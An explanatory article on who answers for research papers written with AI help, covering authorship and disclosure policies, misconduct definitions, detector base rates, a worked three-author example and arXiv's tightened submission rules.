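# Accountability and error correction when AI systems contribute to published research

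## How research is normally checked, signed and corrected

Accountability for a research paper is the duty of a person or body to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. By long convention, that duty falls on the paper's named authors. Editors, unpaid experts and later readers form a loose system that catches some of the mistakes. This arrangement relies on the assumptions that whoever signs an argument understands it, and that writing an argument takes at least as much effort as checking it. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write prose, proofs and computer code on request, make both assumptions less reliable.

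### What authors promise when they sign

Researchers who sign a paper take on three duties. They must make sure the result is correct, name the people and works from which their ideas, methods and results came (attribution), and correct any error that turns up. A paper can meet one of these duties and fail another. Many correct proofs, for example, omit a source.

Professional bodies agree that authors are responsible for the correctness of their papers. The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) leaves final responsibility with the authors even after an expert has examined the work for a journal. The International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) adds that every author should know the article and be able to explain it, except for sections that the paper assigns to particular co-authors. Authors who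 meet this standard can help readers who get stuck in a proof.

The American Mathematical Society's *Ethical Guidelines* (2005, last revised in 2022) extend the duty to give credit beyond published papers to unpublished material, websites and results that have only been announced. Authors may not claim to have found a result independently on the grounds that they never looked at widely available work. The society says credit matters because careers depend on recognition and because the community needs to know when and where an idea entered mathematics. The guidelines also ask authors to correct erroneous work in good time or withdraw it. The European code applies the duty to correct to missing credits as well as false theorems.

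In medicine, researchers must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work to qualify as authors. This is one of four criteria the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. The corresponding author should also stay available after publication to answer critics and supply data.

None of this has much legal force. The American Mathematical Society states that it cannot enforce its guidelines. Authors keep their word mostly to protect their reputations.

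### From draft to publication

Mathematicians usually post a finished draft as a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has reviewed it. They submit it to a preprint server such as arXiv, where a moderator, usually a volunteer, decides whether to accept it but does not check its proofs. Posting dates a claim, so mathematicians can settle a dispute over who came first without waiting for a journal.

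Authors can correct an arXiv preprint by posting a new version, and all the earlier versions stay public (*To replace an article*). They can also withdraw a paper from consideration, but arXiv does not completely remove a paper after announcing it (*Withdrawing an article*). Instead, arXiv adds a new version that omits the text and gives a public reason for the withdrawal, while the old versions stay readable. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) assembled a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers.

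bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) allows the life sciences server to withdraw an article itself when an author's institution reports fraud or unethical behaviour. Because the server lacks the resources to investigate, it sends readers with suspicions to that institution.

A journal's editor decides which papers to publish and may reject one without outside advice. If a paper looks promising, the editor sends it to a referee, an expert who checks papers before a journal or conference accepts them. The referee's recommendation does not bind the editor. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have come to accept proofs, dates the first written referee reports to the 1830s, at the Royal Society in London. The journal *Nature* began to require them for every paper only in 1973.

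The fullest account of refereeing in mathematics is *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), which draws on interviews with 95 people, 87 of them journal editors. The most prestigious journals first collect quick opinions on whether a result matters, and only then ask someone, usually one person, to check that it is true. The International Mathematical Union recommends at least three reports, but editors told Greiffenhagen that reading a proof properly takes too much work to duplicate. A typical review takes eight to ten hours, compared with two to six in other disciplines, and some take far longer. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) describes spending weeks on a 104-page paper in his own field, and he trusted the authors enough not to check every detail.

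Few referees read a paper line by line. They look for the place where the difficulty has to be. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees would open a 70-page paper on a familiar problem at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Referees skim what seems plausible and slow down where a result looks too strong for its methods. They also tend to be less strict with authors who have a good record. They seldom find fatal errors this way. More often they find a gap, a step they cannot follow, which the author can usually fill. In 1993, however, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took Wiles and Richard Taylor a year to close.

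A paper's acceptance means that at least one competent person found it believable. Editors know this. One editor assigned the author 100% of the responsibility for correctness and the referee 85%, and accepted that the shares total more than 100%.

### When someone finds a mistake

Most errors in mathematics are discovered when someone tries to build on a theorem, or to prove it another way, and finds that it fails. Errors in a paper that nobody uses may therefore never be corrected. Greiffenhagen's editors thought that authors discover more of their own errors than anyone else does.

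A correction is a notice that a journal publishes to fix an error without retracting the paper. Publishers often name corrections according to who made the error. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals*, for example, uses "corrigendum" for an author's error and "erratum" for the journal's. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* limits corrections to factual errors that the authors should have recognised at the time. Matters of scientific debate belong in letters or new papers.

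A retraction is a stronger notice, in which a journal tells readers that they should no longer rely on a published paper. *Retraction guidelines* (2025), from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, reserve it for flaws so serious that the findings cannot be relied on. The cause may be fraud or an honest mistake, since the purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish anyone. The editor makes the final decision unless they are compromised or have a conflict of interest.

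When an editor has good reason to worry about a paper but too little evidence for a verdict, the journal can publish an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem. COPE recommends one when the inquiry will take some time, for instance several months, as the news site Retraction Watch reported in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

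An outside reader who spots an error has the least power to get it corrected. Under the European Mathematical Society's code, a journal should publish a correction or retraction when the author reports a mistake. When a third party reports it, the editor should consider the matter carefully and react proportionately, which can mean doing very little.

### How proofs differ from experiments

A mathematical paper contains its own evidence, at least in principle, because a reader with the right training and enough time can follow the whole argument. Some of Greiffenhagen's interviewees compared this to repeating an experiment. Readers of a laboratory paper cannot see the apparatus and data it describes, so they have to trust that the equipment worked and that the authors reported the results honestly. Some journals therefore ask for a guarantor, at least one author who has full access to the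 data and takes responsibility for its integrity and for the accuracy of the analysis. The Council of Science Editors includes this policy in its *Editor Roles and Responsibilities*.

In Retraction Watch's *Retractions aren't enough* (2016), a researcher describes errors he had to correct in two of his own articles. One article contained a false theorem, which he learned of years later when somebody mailed him a counterexample. In the other, his team had miscoded a key variable, which made all the empirical results meaningless. A reader would have been unlikely to spot the miscoding from the text alone, and it emerged only when a later collaborator tried to replicate and extend the work.

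The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Proofs rely on other papers, and perhaps five people in the world can follow every detail of some proofs. Experts who read a proof closely may still disagree about it. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Six years later, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they believed no small change could repair, and Mochizuki rejected their reading. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, after a committee that did not include him made the decision. Fukui records that mathematicians have still not accepted the proof.

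Nobody has good figures for how many published proofs are wrong. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport examined 84 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman, an unusually careful reader. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviewed papers, a third, contained a serious error, and that 11 of those stated a false result. He warns against generalising from this sample, which comes from one small field. Published corrections are much rarer than errors. Fukui cites work by Joseph Grcar, who found that mathematics is about as prone to error as other fields but has a very low rate of printed correction. Biomedical journals also correct few papers, although the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* notes that the number is rising.

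Mathematicians often know of errors in published papers that have not been corrected in print. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that the paper usually stays as it is while "the correction lives in the folklore of the community". In an example from his own work, a co-author told him privately that a proof in their 2023 paper misdescribed certain functions, though the theorem still seems to hold.

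That last detail partly explains the habit. Granville argues that mathematicians mainly want the plan of a proof, and that an experienced reader can often reconstruct the details, so a specialist may not think a broken step merits a formal notice. Another reason may be how the profession treats readers who report errors. Stoimenow (2012), in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, complains that they are treated as attackers of reputations. His essay is a protest without survey data, so it cannot show how common the experience is.

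Folklore works tolerably for people inside a field but doesn't help newcomers. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees watched a doctoral student present a finished result and saw that it had to be false. The student had checked all his own computations but had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. Two of the false theorems in Lamport's sample were wrong for the same reason. A language model that learns from published work is in much the same position as that student.

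### What AI systems change

One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees called refereeing "almost as hard as writing your own paper if you do it well". As long as writing and refereeing took similar effort, authors could not easily produce papers faster than referees could check them. Now a language model can produce a plausible manuscript with very little human labour, while checking it still takes a person as much work as before. Castillo-Ramirez estimates that a mathematician can confirm one specific objection in a few minutes, but that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

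AI-generated text is also harder to judge by how it reads. Referees told Greiffenhagen that sudden carelessness in the writing puts them on guard. Smooth prose removes that clue, and ICMJE warns that AI output can sound authoritative and still be incorrect. A fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist, typically comes from a language model and can look exactly like a real one until somebody tries to find the source.

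Unlike other fields, mathematics can reduce the work of checking with machine-checked proofs, which are written in a formal language, such as Lean, that lets a computer verify every step. But these proofs do not ensure that a person understands the argument, and AI has made this a problem that the old rules were not written to handle. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, restates the traditional norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group observes that AI systems now produce arguments that the people who prompted them can neither understand nor verify.

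The most famous example is a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge found with the AI model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. He posted 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, which explained that there was no paper because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. Within a day the organisations behind Lean and its library had certified the proof, so its correctness did not depend on whether he could explain it. Attribution still depended on his understanding, because it is hard to credit the source of an idea that one cannot yet recognise. When an AI-written argument is in ordinary prose and has not been checked by computer, a signatory who does not understand it cannot vouch for its correctness either.

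## Who answers for a paper written with AI, and what must be disclosed

Within three months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, publishers had decided that a paper's human authors answer for all of it, including whatever an AI system wrote, and that an AI system could not be listed as an author. Editors and professional societies have mostly repeated that rule since. They agree much less about disclosure, a statement in the paper of which AI system the authors used and for what, and many authors disclose nothing.

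### The authorship rules

Several bodies have borrowed their wording from COPE. In a position statement of 13 February, COPE (2023) ruled out AI authors because AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It added that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. COPE holds human authors fully responsible for their manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool", and liable for any breach of publication ethics. The American Mathematical Society adopted this text as its own policy in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

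*Nature* had announced the same rule about three weeks earlier. Its publisher, Springer Nature, states in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that authorship carries accountability, which "cannot be effectively applied to LLMs" (large language models). The publisher writes that these models do not "currently" meet its authorship criteria, so it could change this policy later. *Science* was stricter at first, barring AI-written text altogether in January 2023. In November it relaxed the ban to permit AI tools if authors disclose them, but it still does not accept AI tools as authors.

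In medicine, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. The committee says in *Use of AI by Authors* that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". In another part of the guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, it tells authors not to cite an AI tool as an author. Because these tools may include other people's work without credit, human authors have to find and cite the proper sources.

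Mathematicians have similar rules. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (updated November 2025) excludes generative AI from authorship because such tools are "unable to be accountable for all aspects of the work". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a group of mathematicians published on 2 June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, lists as one of the field's values that results have specific authors, who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. arXiv's code of conduct makes each person who signs a paper fully responsible for all its contents, however they were produced. arXiv can ban authors for a year if they fail to meet this responsibility.

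The Association for Computing Machinery, where theoretical computer scientists often publish, requires every author to be "an identifiable human being", to have made a substantial intellectual contribution and to take full responsibility for all the content. The mathematician Michael Harris reproduces these criteria in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

By late 2024, publishers had almost reached consensus on AI disclosure and authorship. Glynn (2024) compiled the policies of 16 publishers and professional bodies, including Elsevier and Wiley, in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*. All 16 required authors to declare AI use in writing, and 14 prohibited listing AI as an author.

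### The argument from accountability

These policies give their reasons in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every author of a paper must be accountable for it.
2. Only a person or body that others can question, bind by an agreement and penalise can be accountable.
3. Nobody can bind or penalise an AI system, which has no legal standing and no career to lose.
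4. So an AI system cannot be an author.
5. Somebody must still be accountable for every part of the paper, so the humans who sign it answer for what the system wrote.

The third premise holds, though for a narrower reason than people sometimes give. A current model can often explain a proof better than the person who prompted it, and can repair a faulty step on request, but it has nothing at stake. A commenter on Harris's post wrote that accountability "can only be meaningful if it can make a difference", and that an AI system's situation is the same whether its output is right or wrong.

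The first premise is weaker because it requires *every* author to be accountable. Another commenter accepts that an AI system cannot take responsibility but would still list it as a coauthor. Under the ACM's rules each human author already answers for the whole paper, so someone would still be accountable for every part of the work. The argument against AI authorship therefore seems to show only that an AI system cannot be a paper's sole author. To keep it off a list that also contains humans, publishers need a further rule that everyone named in a byline must be accountable, and that is a decision about what bylines are for. Harris, who supports human authorship, similarly regards the Leiden Declaration's position as political and does not think it follows from the concept of an author.

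### Work that humans already sign without checking

Scientists have long put their names to work that they did not check themselves. In 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two teams at the CERN laboratory, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors. Nobody expects each of them to defend every calibration. The arrangement is tolerable because some physicist takes responsibility for each component and can answer colleagues' questions about it. If a language model does one of those jobs and nobody checks its work, the person colleagues ask can only report what the model wrote.

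Computer-assisted proofs are a closer match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with a program that worked through well over a thousand cases, far more than they could check by hand. They took responsibility for the program's work, and nobody proposed the program as an author. This supports the fifth step of the argument. But Appel and Haken had designed the procedure and could explain why running it would prove the theorem, and anyone with a suitable computer could rerun it. Someone who pastes in a model's argument may not know why its steps hold, but the argument is ordinary mathematical text, which a competent reader can check without knowing anything about the model.

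The LMS requires authors to declare any use of AI, but they must declare general mathematical software only when they use it for substantial parts of the work.

Some cases fit neither pattern. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow imagines a mathematician who writes a paper by email with a student, each doing half the work, and then learns that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the answers. Fortnow would remove the student from the author list, but finds it strange to call it a solo paper when the mathematician did only half the thinking.

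Max Lieblich, a mathematician at the University of Washington, would close that gap by treating AI contributions like human ones. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 031* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, he proposes coauthorship for substantive contributions and an acknowledgment for assistance. Under this scheme, Fortnow's mathematician would list ChatGPT as a coauthor, which would reflect the division of labour more accurately than a single name.

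A byline tells readers whom to credit and whom to hold to account. Lieblich's proposal would improve how it assigns credit but somewhat weaken accountability, because a reader who finds an error could no longer assume that everyone listed is accountable. Editors could fix this by marking which authors are accountable, but that would restore the distinction Lieblich removed under another name. The ACM already has a place for contributions that fall short of authorship, an acknowledgments section with explicitly described roles. A model has no use for the prestige of authorship, so its discovery of a paper's key idea could be recorded there instead.

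Mathematicians have not settled who answers for a paper written with AI or what must be disclosed. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) list nine principles in *AI and Mathematical Research*, including that the profession must rethink authorship and recognition. They pair this with the principle that requirements for correctness apply whatever tool is used.

### Papers signed by a company

OpenAI has tried to separate credit from responsibility in a different way. When it presented ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026, it said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how the result came about. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and the company wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Harris quotes this statement and a private message from one of the Leiden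 Declaration's authors, who summed up the company's position as "all responsibility and no credit".

COPE's legal objection to AI authors does not apply to companies, which can hold copyright, sign licences and declare conflicts of interest. A company also has a reputation to protect and far more money for fixing mistakes than a doctoral student has. A company would qualify as an author if accountability were only a matter of legal standing.

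When a company is the author of a paper and a reader has a question about a particular step, no single person at the company is required to know the answer. The employee who prepared the manuscript may not understand it, or may have left, and the reader does not know whom to write to. The ACM permits pseudonyms if the author gives it accurate contact details, but it does not permit collective authorship, so the publisher must be able to reach a particular human even if the public does not know who that is. Harris points out that OpenAI would have to name people before it could publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal.

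Sanctions are also harder to apply to companies. A journal can refuse a company's next paper, but a company that posts results on its own site doesn't need the journal. Universities can discipline staff, and funders can withhold grants, but neither has that power over a company that pays for its own research. The remaining sanction is embarrassment, which can be considerable when the company also uses the results to advertise its models.

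Nobody outside the company can force it to correct a manuscript on its own website either. AGMAI therefore recommends that AI labs deposit results in independent repositories that record later changes. AGMAI sees no need for new arrangements when a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result. It says that person should post the preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as authors already do.

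Fortnow thinks a company's claim to authorship ends when it releases the model. He considers a publicly available model a tool, so somebody outside OpenAI who uses one to solve an open problem, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but need not add OpenAI as a coauthor. If somebody builds an AI mathematician that reads papers and writes its own with no prompting, he considers the builder the author. Every paper then has a person or company as its author, although in the last case the builder may have no idea what the paper is about.

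### When an invention counts as misconduct

Authors can be accountable for an error without having been dishonest. US policy defines research misconduct as fabrication (making up data or results and recording or reporting them), falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research or in reporting its results. The definition excludes honest error. To find misconduct, an institution must show that it is more likely than not that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

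The word "reckless" matters most for AI. Suppose a biologist asks a model to tidy a table, the model fills three empty cells with plausible numbers, and the biologist publishes them without noticing. Nobody intended to invent data, and the biologist did not know it had happened. Under the regulation of the US Public Health Service, whose agencies fund most federal medical research, researchers are reckless if they report results with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The government added that definition in 2024, and institutions had to comply with the revised rules from January 2026.

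The biologist was reckless if the risk was known and they were indifferent to it. After warnings like ICMJE's, it is hard to deny that the risk was known. A biologist who compared the table with the laboratory notebook and missed one cell made a mistake, but one who never looked has a much weaker defence. The researcher must prove honest error to use it as a defence, so a record of the checks is worth keeping.

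Invented citations fit the definition of fabrication less well, because a reference is not ordinarily data or a result. A list of non-existent papers may therefore fall outside it, however careless the author was. In a systematic review, where the studies are the data, inventing a study looks much more like fabrication. A university or journal can still punish invented references under its own rules.

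The definition of research misconduct hardly applies to a false proof. A mathematician who publishes a model's faulty argument in good faith has invented no data and, in most cases, has only made an error. The Public Health Service's regulation also covers only research that the service supports, and other agencies apply their own versions to the work they fund, so none of these rules covers mathematics that a company pays for itself.

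### What authors must disclose

Nearly every publisher wants a statement about AI, but the details they ask for differ. COPE requires authors who use AI to write, make images, or collect and analyse data to say in the methods section which tool they used and how. ICMJE asks for a description in both the cover letter and the paper. The LMS has the broadest rule of the mathematics bodies covered here, requiring authors to declare AI that they used to generate ideas, perform calculations, construct or verify proofs, improve their language, "or in any other manner".

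Springer Nature, by contrast, has exempted copy editing. A mathematician who used a chatbot only to smooth the English would have to disclose it to the LMS but not to Springer Nature. The University of Edinburgh's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use* (2025) recorded the same Springer Nature wording in April 2025. The publisher has since sorted uses by risk. The August 2026 version of *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) gives an amber rating to extensive copy editing, comparing results with the literature and suggesting methods, which means authors may use AI for these tasks if they supervise and verify the output and disclose what they did. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) reports that Springer told his journal's editorial board it would make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of the year.

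Policies in other fields are just as uneven. According to the website Manusights, *Science* does not require authors to declare AI used for language polishing, literature searches or reformatting code. Manusights adds that the journal's editorial policies nonetheless tell authors to note AI that helped with the writing or presentation, which could reasonably confuse them. In *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, Reiter and Berinsky (2026) ask authors at the *American Journal of Political Science* to describe the specific tasks they gave to AI, both in the manuscript and in a questionnaire. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, prohibits some uses and explained its reasons in an August 2026 revision, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

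The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that authors should disclose more when the AI use carries more risk. AI that analyses data or writes code affects whether others can reproduce a result, so authors should explain it in detail, while language editing generally needs no extra disclosure. In mathematics, the same principle would require more disclosure when a model supplied a proof than when it corrected the proof's grammar. Authors can blur this distinction unintentionally, because "proofreading", as De Bie notes, could mean checking either the language or the mathematics.

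### The case for detailed statements, and the objection from shame

In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of AI use. He had long favoured disclosure, but became alarmed while serving on the committee that selects papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. The conference already required authors to disclose AI use, but he found the requirement so vague and full of loopholes that it was practically useless. Authors who broke it wasted reviewers' time and seldom faced any penalty. Even among conscientious authors, only a few gave enough detail to help.

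In one case, authors confirmed in their reply to the referees that they had never read their own submission. A language model had written all of it, and they were testing whether the paper would get past human referees. They also planned to use the referees' reports to train their paper-writing model. SODA hides authors' names from its reviewers, so Kretschmer could not tell who they were. Anonymous review protects authors from prejudice, but it also means that referees review a paper before they know who, if anyone, takes responsibility for it.

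Kretschmer grants that compulsory statements will not solve all of this. People who submit papers they have not read will presumably also lie on a form. In those cases, a clear rule mainly lets the committee reject the paper without first finding the mathematical error. Honest authors benefit more directly, because a referee who knows that a model proved Lemma 4 can start checking there. Kretschmer opens his own essay with such a statement. It names the model and the four things the model did, including finding examples and assembling the bibliography, and says that a human wrote all the text.

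In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts asks for still more disclosure, in a full methods section that could easily fill a page. She argues that mathematicians never needed one because they all worked in much the same way: they read, talked at a whiteboard, went for walks and wrote up the result. Now that some of them use AI, she thinks readers need to know how. She considers a sentence such as "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1, 2, and 3" insufficient because it only distributes credit. She compares these mathematicians to astronomers, who cannot learn about planets without learning about their telescopes.

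In Torres's summary, Lieblich argues that a norm of disclosing AI use attaches shame to it, because people disclose things like conflicts of interest and criminal records, whereas they thank colleagues. There is some evidence that authors feel this shame. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to others, yet hesitate to mention it in a paper because others might judge them. The account is anecdotal, but when De Bie wrote to authors about their statements, a few similarly refused to name the model they had used.

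His alternative addresses part of the problem, since thanking a model in the acknowledgments may well feel more natural than confessing to using it. But a referee could not tell which lemma to check from the usual line of thanks for helpful conversations. De Bie's own recommendation, that authors who used no AI should say so too, seems more promising. If every paper carries a statement, having one no longer singles anyone out, although its contents still may.

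### How many authors disclose

De Bie also opened all 152 papers that appeared on arXiv in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026, including papers cross-listed from other fields. His counts for the two fields differed little.

| AI statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| States that the authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI for language, typesetting or figures only | 8 | 5.3% |
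| AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks the last figure probably understates real use, plausibly, since the 85 papers with no statement about AI must come both from people who didn't use it and from people who preferred not to say. The count covers one week and two specialities, but it still shows that many mathematicians are willing to declare substantial use without a compulsory form. He then emailed every paper's authors, and several of the 33 who had replied by the time he wrote promised to add a statement in their next version.

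In medicine, far fewer authors have declared any use of AI. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters that put the share between 3.3% and 5.7% for manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals. Both percentages are probably too low, according to the summary. At the JAMA Network, 68% of the declared uses concerned language.

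Studies that compare declarations with signs of AI in the same papers suggest that most AI use goes undisclosed. The American Association for Cancer Research ran detection software over manuscripts submitted to its journals and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the association required it. In 2025 Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that declared AI use, or roughly one in a thousand. They also found that AI writing had grown just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

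A study reported in October 2026 found AI writing in 29% of US dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The figure doesn't show how many students broke rules, because a student whose university permits AI editing has done nothing wrong.

Glynn looked for cases that could be identified without statistics by searching Google Scholar for phrases that chatbots leave behind, such as "as an AI language model". He collected 500 published papers in which authors had apparently pasted in a chatbot's output without reading it. About a fifth came from major publishers. Journals or publishers had corrected very few of the papers, and sometimes did so badly. One medical article still referred to the author's "last knowledge update in September 2023" after the journal had published an erratum. The search finds only careless cases, because it misses papers whose authors deleted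 the telltale phrases.

### Why a detector's verdict is not enough

Editors who suspect undeclared AI use can run a manuscript through detection software, which estimates from the style whether a model wrote it. How much a positive result proves depends on how common AI text is among the papers tested, which statisticians call the base rate. Let *b* be that share, *s* the share of AI-written papers that the detector flags, and *f* the share of human-written papers that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged papers that humans in fact wrote is

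$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+sb}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 manuscripts and a detector that catches 90% of AI text. All the numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real product.

| AI-written share (*b*) | False-alarm rate (*f*) | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Human-written share of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 2,700 | 70 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
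| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 73% |

In the first row, a flag is strong evidence, but a journal that punished everyone flagged would still punish 70 sets of authors wrongly. In the last row, most of the flagged authors are innocent. An editor who tests only papers whose authors have signed a statement that they used no AI might well face the situation in the last row, since most people who sign one are probably telling the truth.

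An editor rarely knows which row applies. False alarms also vary with the writer. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Newer software is much better, but an average error rate is still a poor guide to how it will judge one author with an unusual style. Harris used a detector called Pangram on OpenAI's statement about authorship and concluded that a model had written the statement's central sentence, but said he had no opinion on the tool's reliability and would not recommend it for rejecting a student's essay.

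Even a correct flag does not establish an offence, because the authors may have used AI only for copy editing that the journal exempts. The software cannot show which coauthor used the model or whether that person checked the output, and a finding of recklessness depends on whether they checked. Editors need more evidence, such as a leftover chatbot phrase, a reference that does not exist, an author who cannot explain a section, or an admission like the one at SODA.

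The same software is much more useful for estimating how common AI use is. Suppose a detector that catches 90% of AI text flagged 29% of a large set of dissertations. The true share would be about 31% if the detector's false-alarm rate were 1%, and about 28% if it were 5%. The estimate changes little, though nobody could say which of the flagged students had used AI.

### Three authors and one false lemma

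Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen write a paper on number theory. Ana proves the main theorem from three lemmas. Ben asks a model to prove the second lemma, reads the answer once, finds it convincing and pastes it in without telling the others. Chen works out the examples. They post the paper on arXiv with no statement about AI use, and a journal publishes it. A year later a reader finds a counterexample to the second lemma, so the proof of the main theorem fails.

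| Rule | Who answers for the false lemma | Was the missing AI statement a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's code of conduct | Ana, Ben and Chen, each for the whole paper | Yes, if the use was significant, as it was here |
| COPE, adopted by the American Mathematical Society | All three | Yes, since AI wrote part of the manuscript |
| LMS | All three, as named authors | Yes; the rule covers constructing proofs |
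| ICMJE, if this were a medical paper | All three | Yes, at submission and in the paper |
| International Mathematical Union's practices for journals | All three should be able to explain the lemma, unless the paper assigns that section to Ben | Depends on the journal |
| US misconduct policy | Probably nobody, if Ben believed the proof | Not misconduct in itself |

Most of the rules hold Ana and Chen responsible even though Ben deceived them by omission, which they may feel is unfair. They signed a paper whose central argument rested on a lemma that neither had checked, and they would be just as responsible if Ben had made the mistake himself. A note in the paper that Ben wrote the section would help them under the International Mathematical Union's practices, but not under arXiv's code. An editor who wanted to punish someone for the missing statement would have good reason to single out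 Ben, if the other two could show they had not known.

The misconduct question would change if Ben had known the lemma was false and published it anyway. It would be harder to answer if the model had supplied a numerical table instead of a proof, because a made-up table is fabricated data and Ben might look reckless for having read it only once.

Under Lieblich's proposal, the model might have been listed as a fourth author, since a lemma on which the whole theorem depends is a substantive contribution. The three humans would still have to write the correction. But Ana and Chen would have seen the extra name before they signed, and the referee would have had a reason to read the second lemma first. A one-line statement that a model had proved that lemma would also have alerted all three of them.

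## How preprint servers limit and penalise submissions

arXiv would probably have accepted the paper by Ana, Ben and Chen, because its moderators do not check proofs. They look for signs that a submission is serious research, and language models have become good at imitating most of those signs. arXiv has tightened its rules several times since October 2025. Most of the new rules restrict who may submit, what kind of paper they may send or how many, whatever the quality of the work. Only the one-year ban that arXiv announced in May 2026 depends on a fault in a particular paper.

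### Endorsement of new authors

Since 21 January 2026, anyone posting for the first time in a section of arXiv has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Before that, an email address at a university or other research institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Ralph Wijers, the Amsterdam astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said arXiv was trying to stem fraudulent submissions.

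The endorser vouches for the newcomer but does not referee the paper. The endorsement rule is hardest on people with few contacts, such as a self-taught mathematician or a student in a department where nobody uses arXiv. It has no effect on an established author who starts using a model to write ten papers a month.

arXiv has also required an English version of every submission since 11 February. Wijers told Physics Today that moderators cannot judge papers in languages they cannot read. The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, which arXiv's administrators called a record.

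### What moderators decide

arXiv's moderators hold the highest degree in their subject. They put each submission in the right category and may decline it if it lacks originality or significance, contains plagiarism or needs substantial revision. They do not give the author feedback. Authors can appeal, but the chair of an arXiv section seldom overrules a moderator's judgment of content and mainly checks whether the moderator followed procedure. In some cases arXiv will not consider an appeal until a journal has accepted the paper.

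Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, says moderators can no longer judge a paper by how well it engages with the relevant literature and methods. Singh (2025) describes a conflict between a paper's surface and its substance. Raphael Wimmer, who studies how people use computers, demonstrated the problem by having Prism, an AI writing tool, write up an experiment he had never carried out. The write-up took 54 seconds (闻乐, 2026).

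arXiv now rejects a larger share of submissions than it used to. The number that it holds back for a closer look has grown even faster, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Either a moderator or a quality-control program can hold a paper, and many of these papers end in rejection. Sigurðsson calls them a major strain on staff and volunteers.

### Reviews and position papers in computer science

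On 31 October 2025 arXiv tightened its computer science rules for review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Authors must now prove that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted the work, or arXiv will probably reject it. According to The Decoder, arXiv does not consider this technically a new rule, because neither type was ever on its list of accepted content and moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology. arXiv says it may extend the restriction to other fields if they receive similarly large numbers of AI-written papers.

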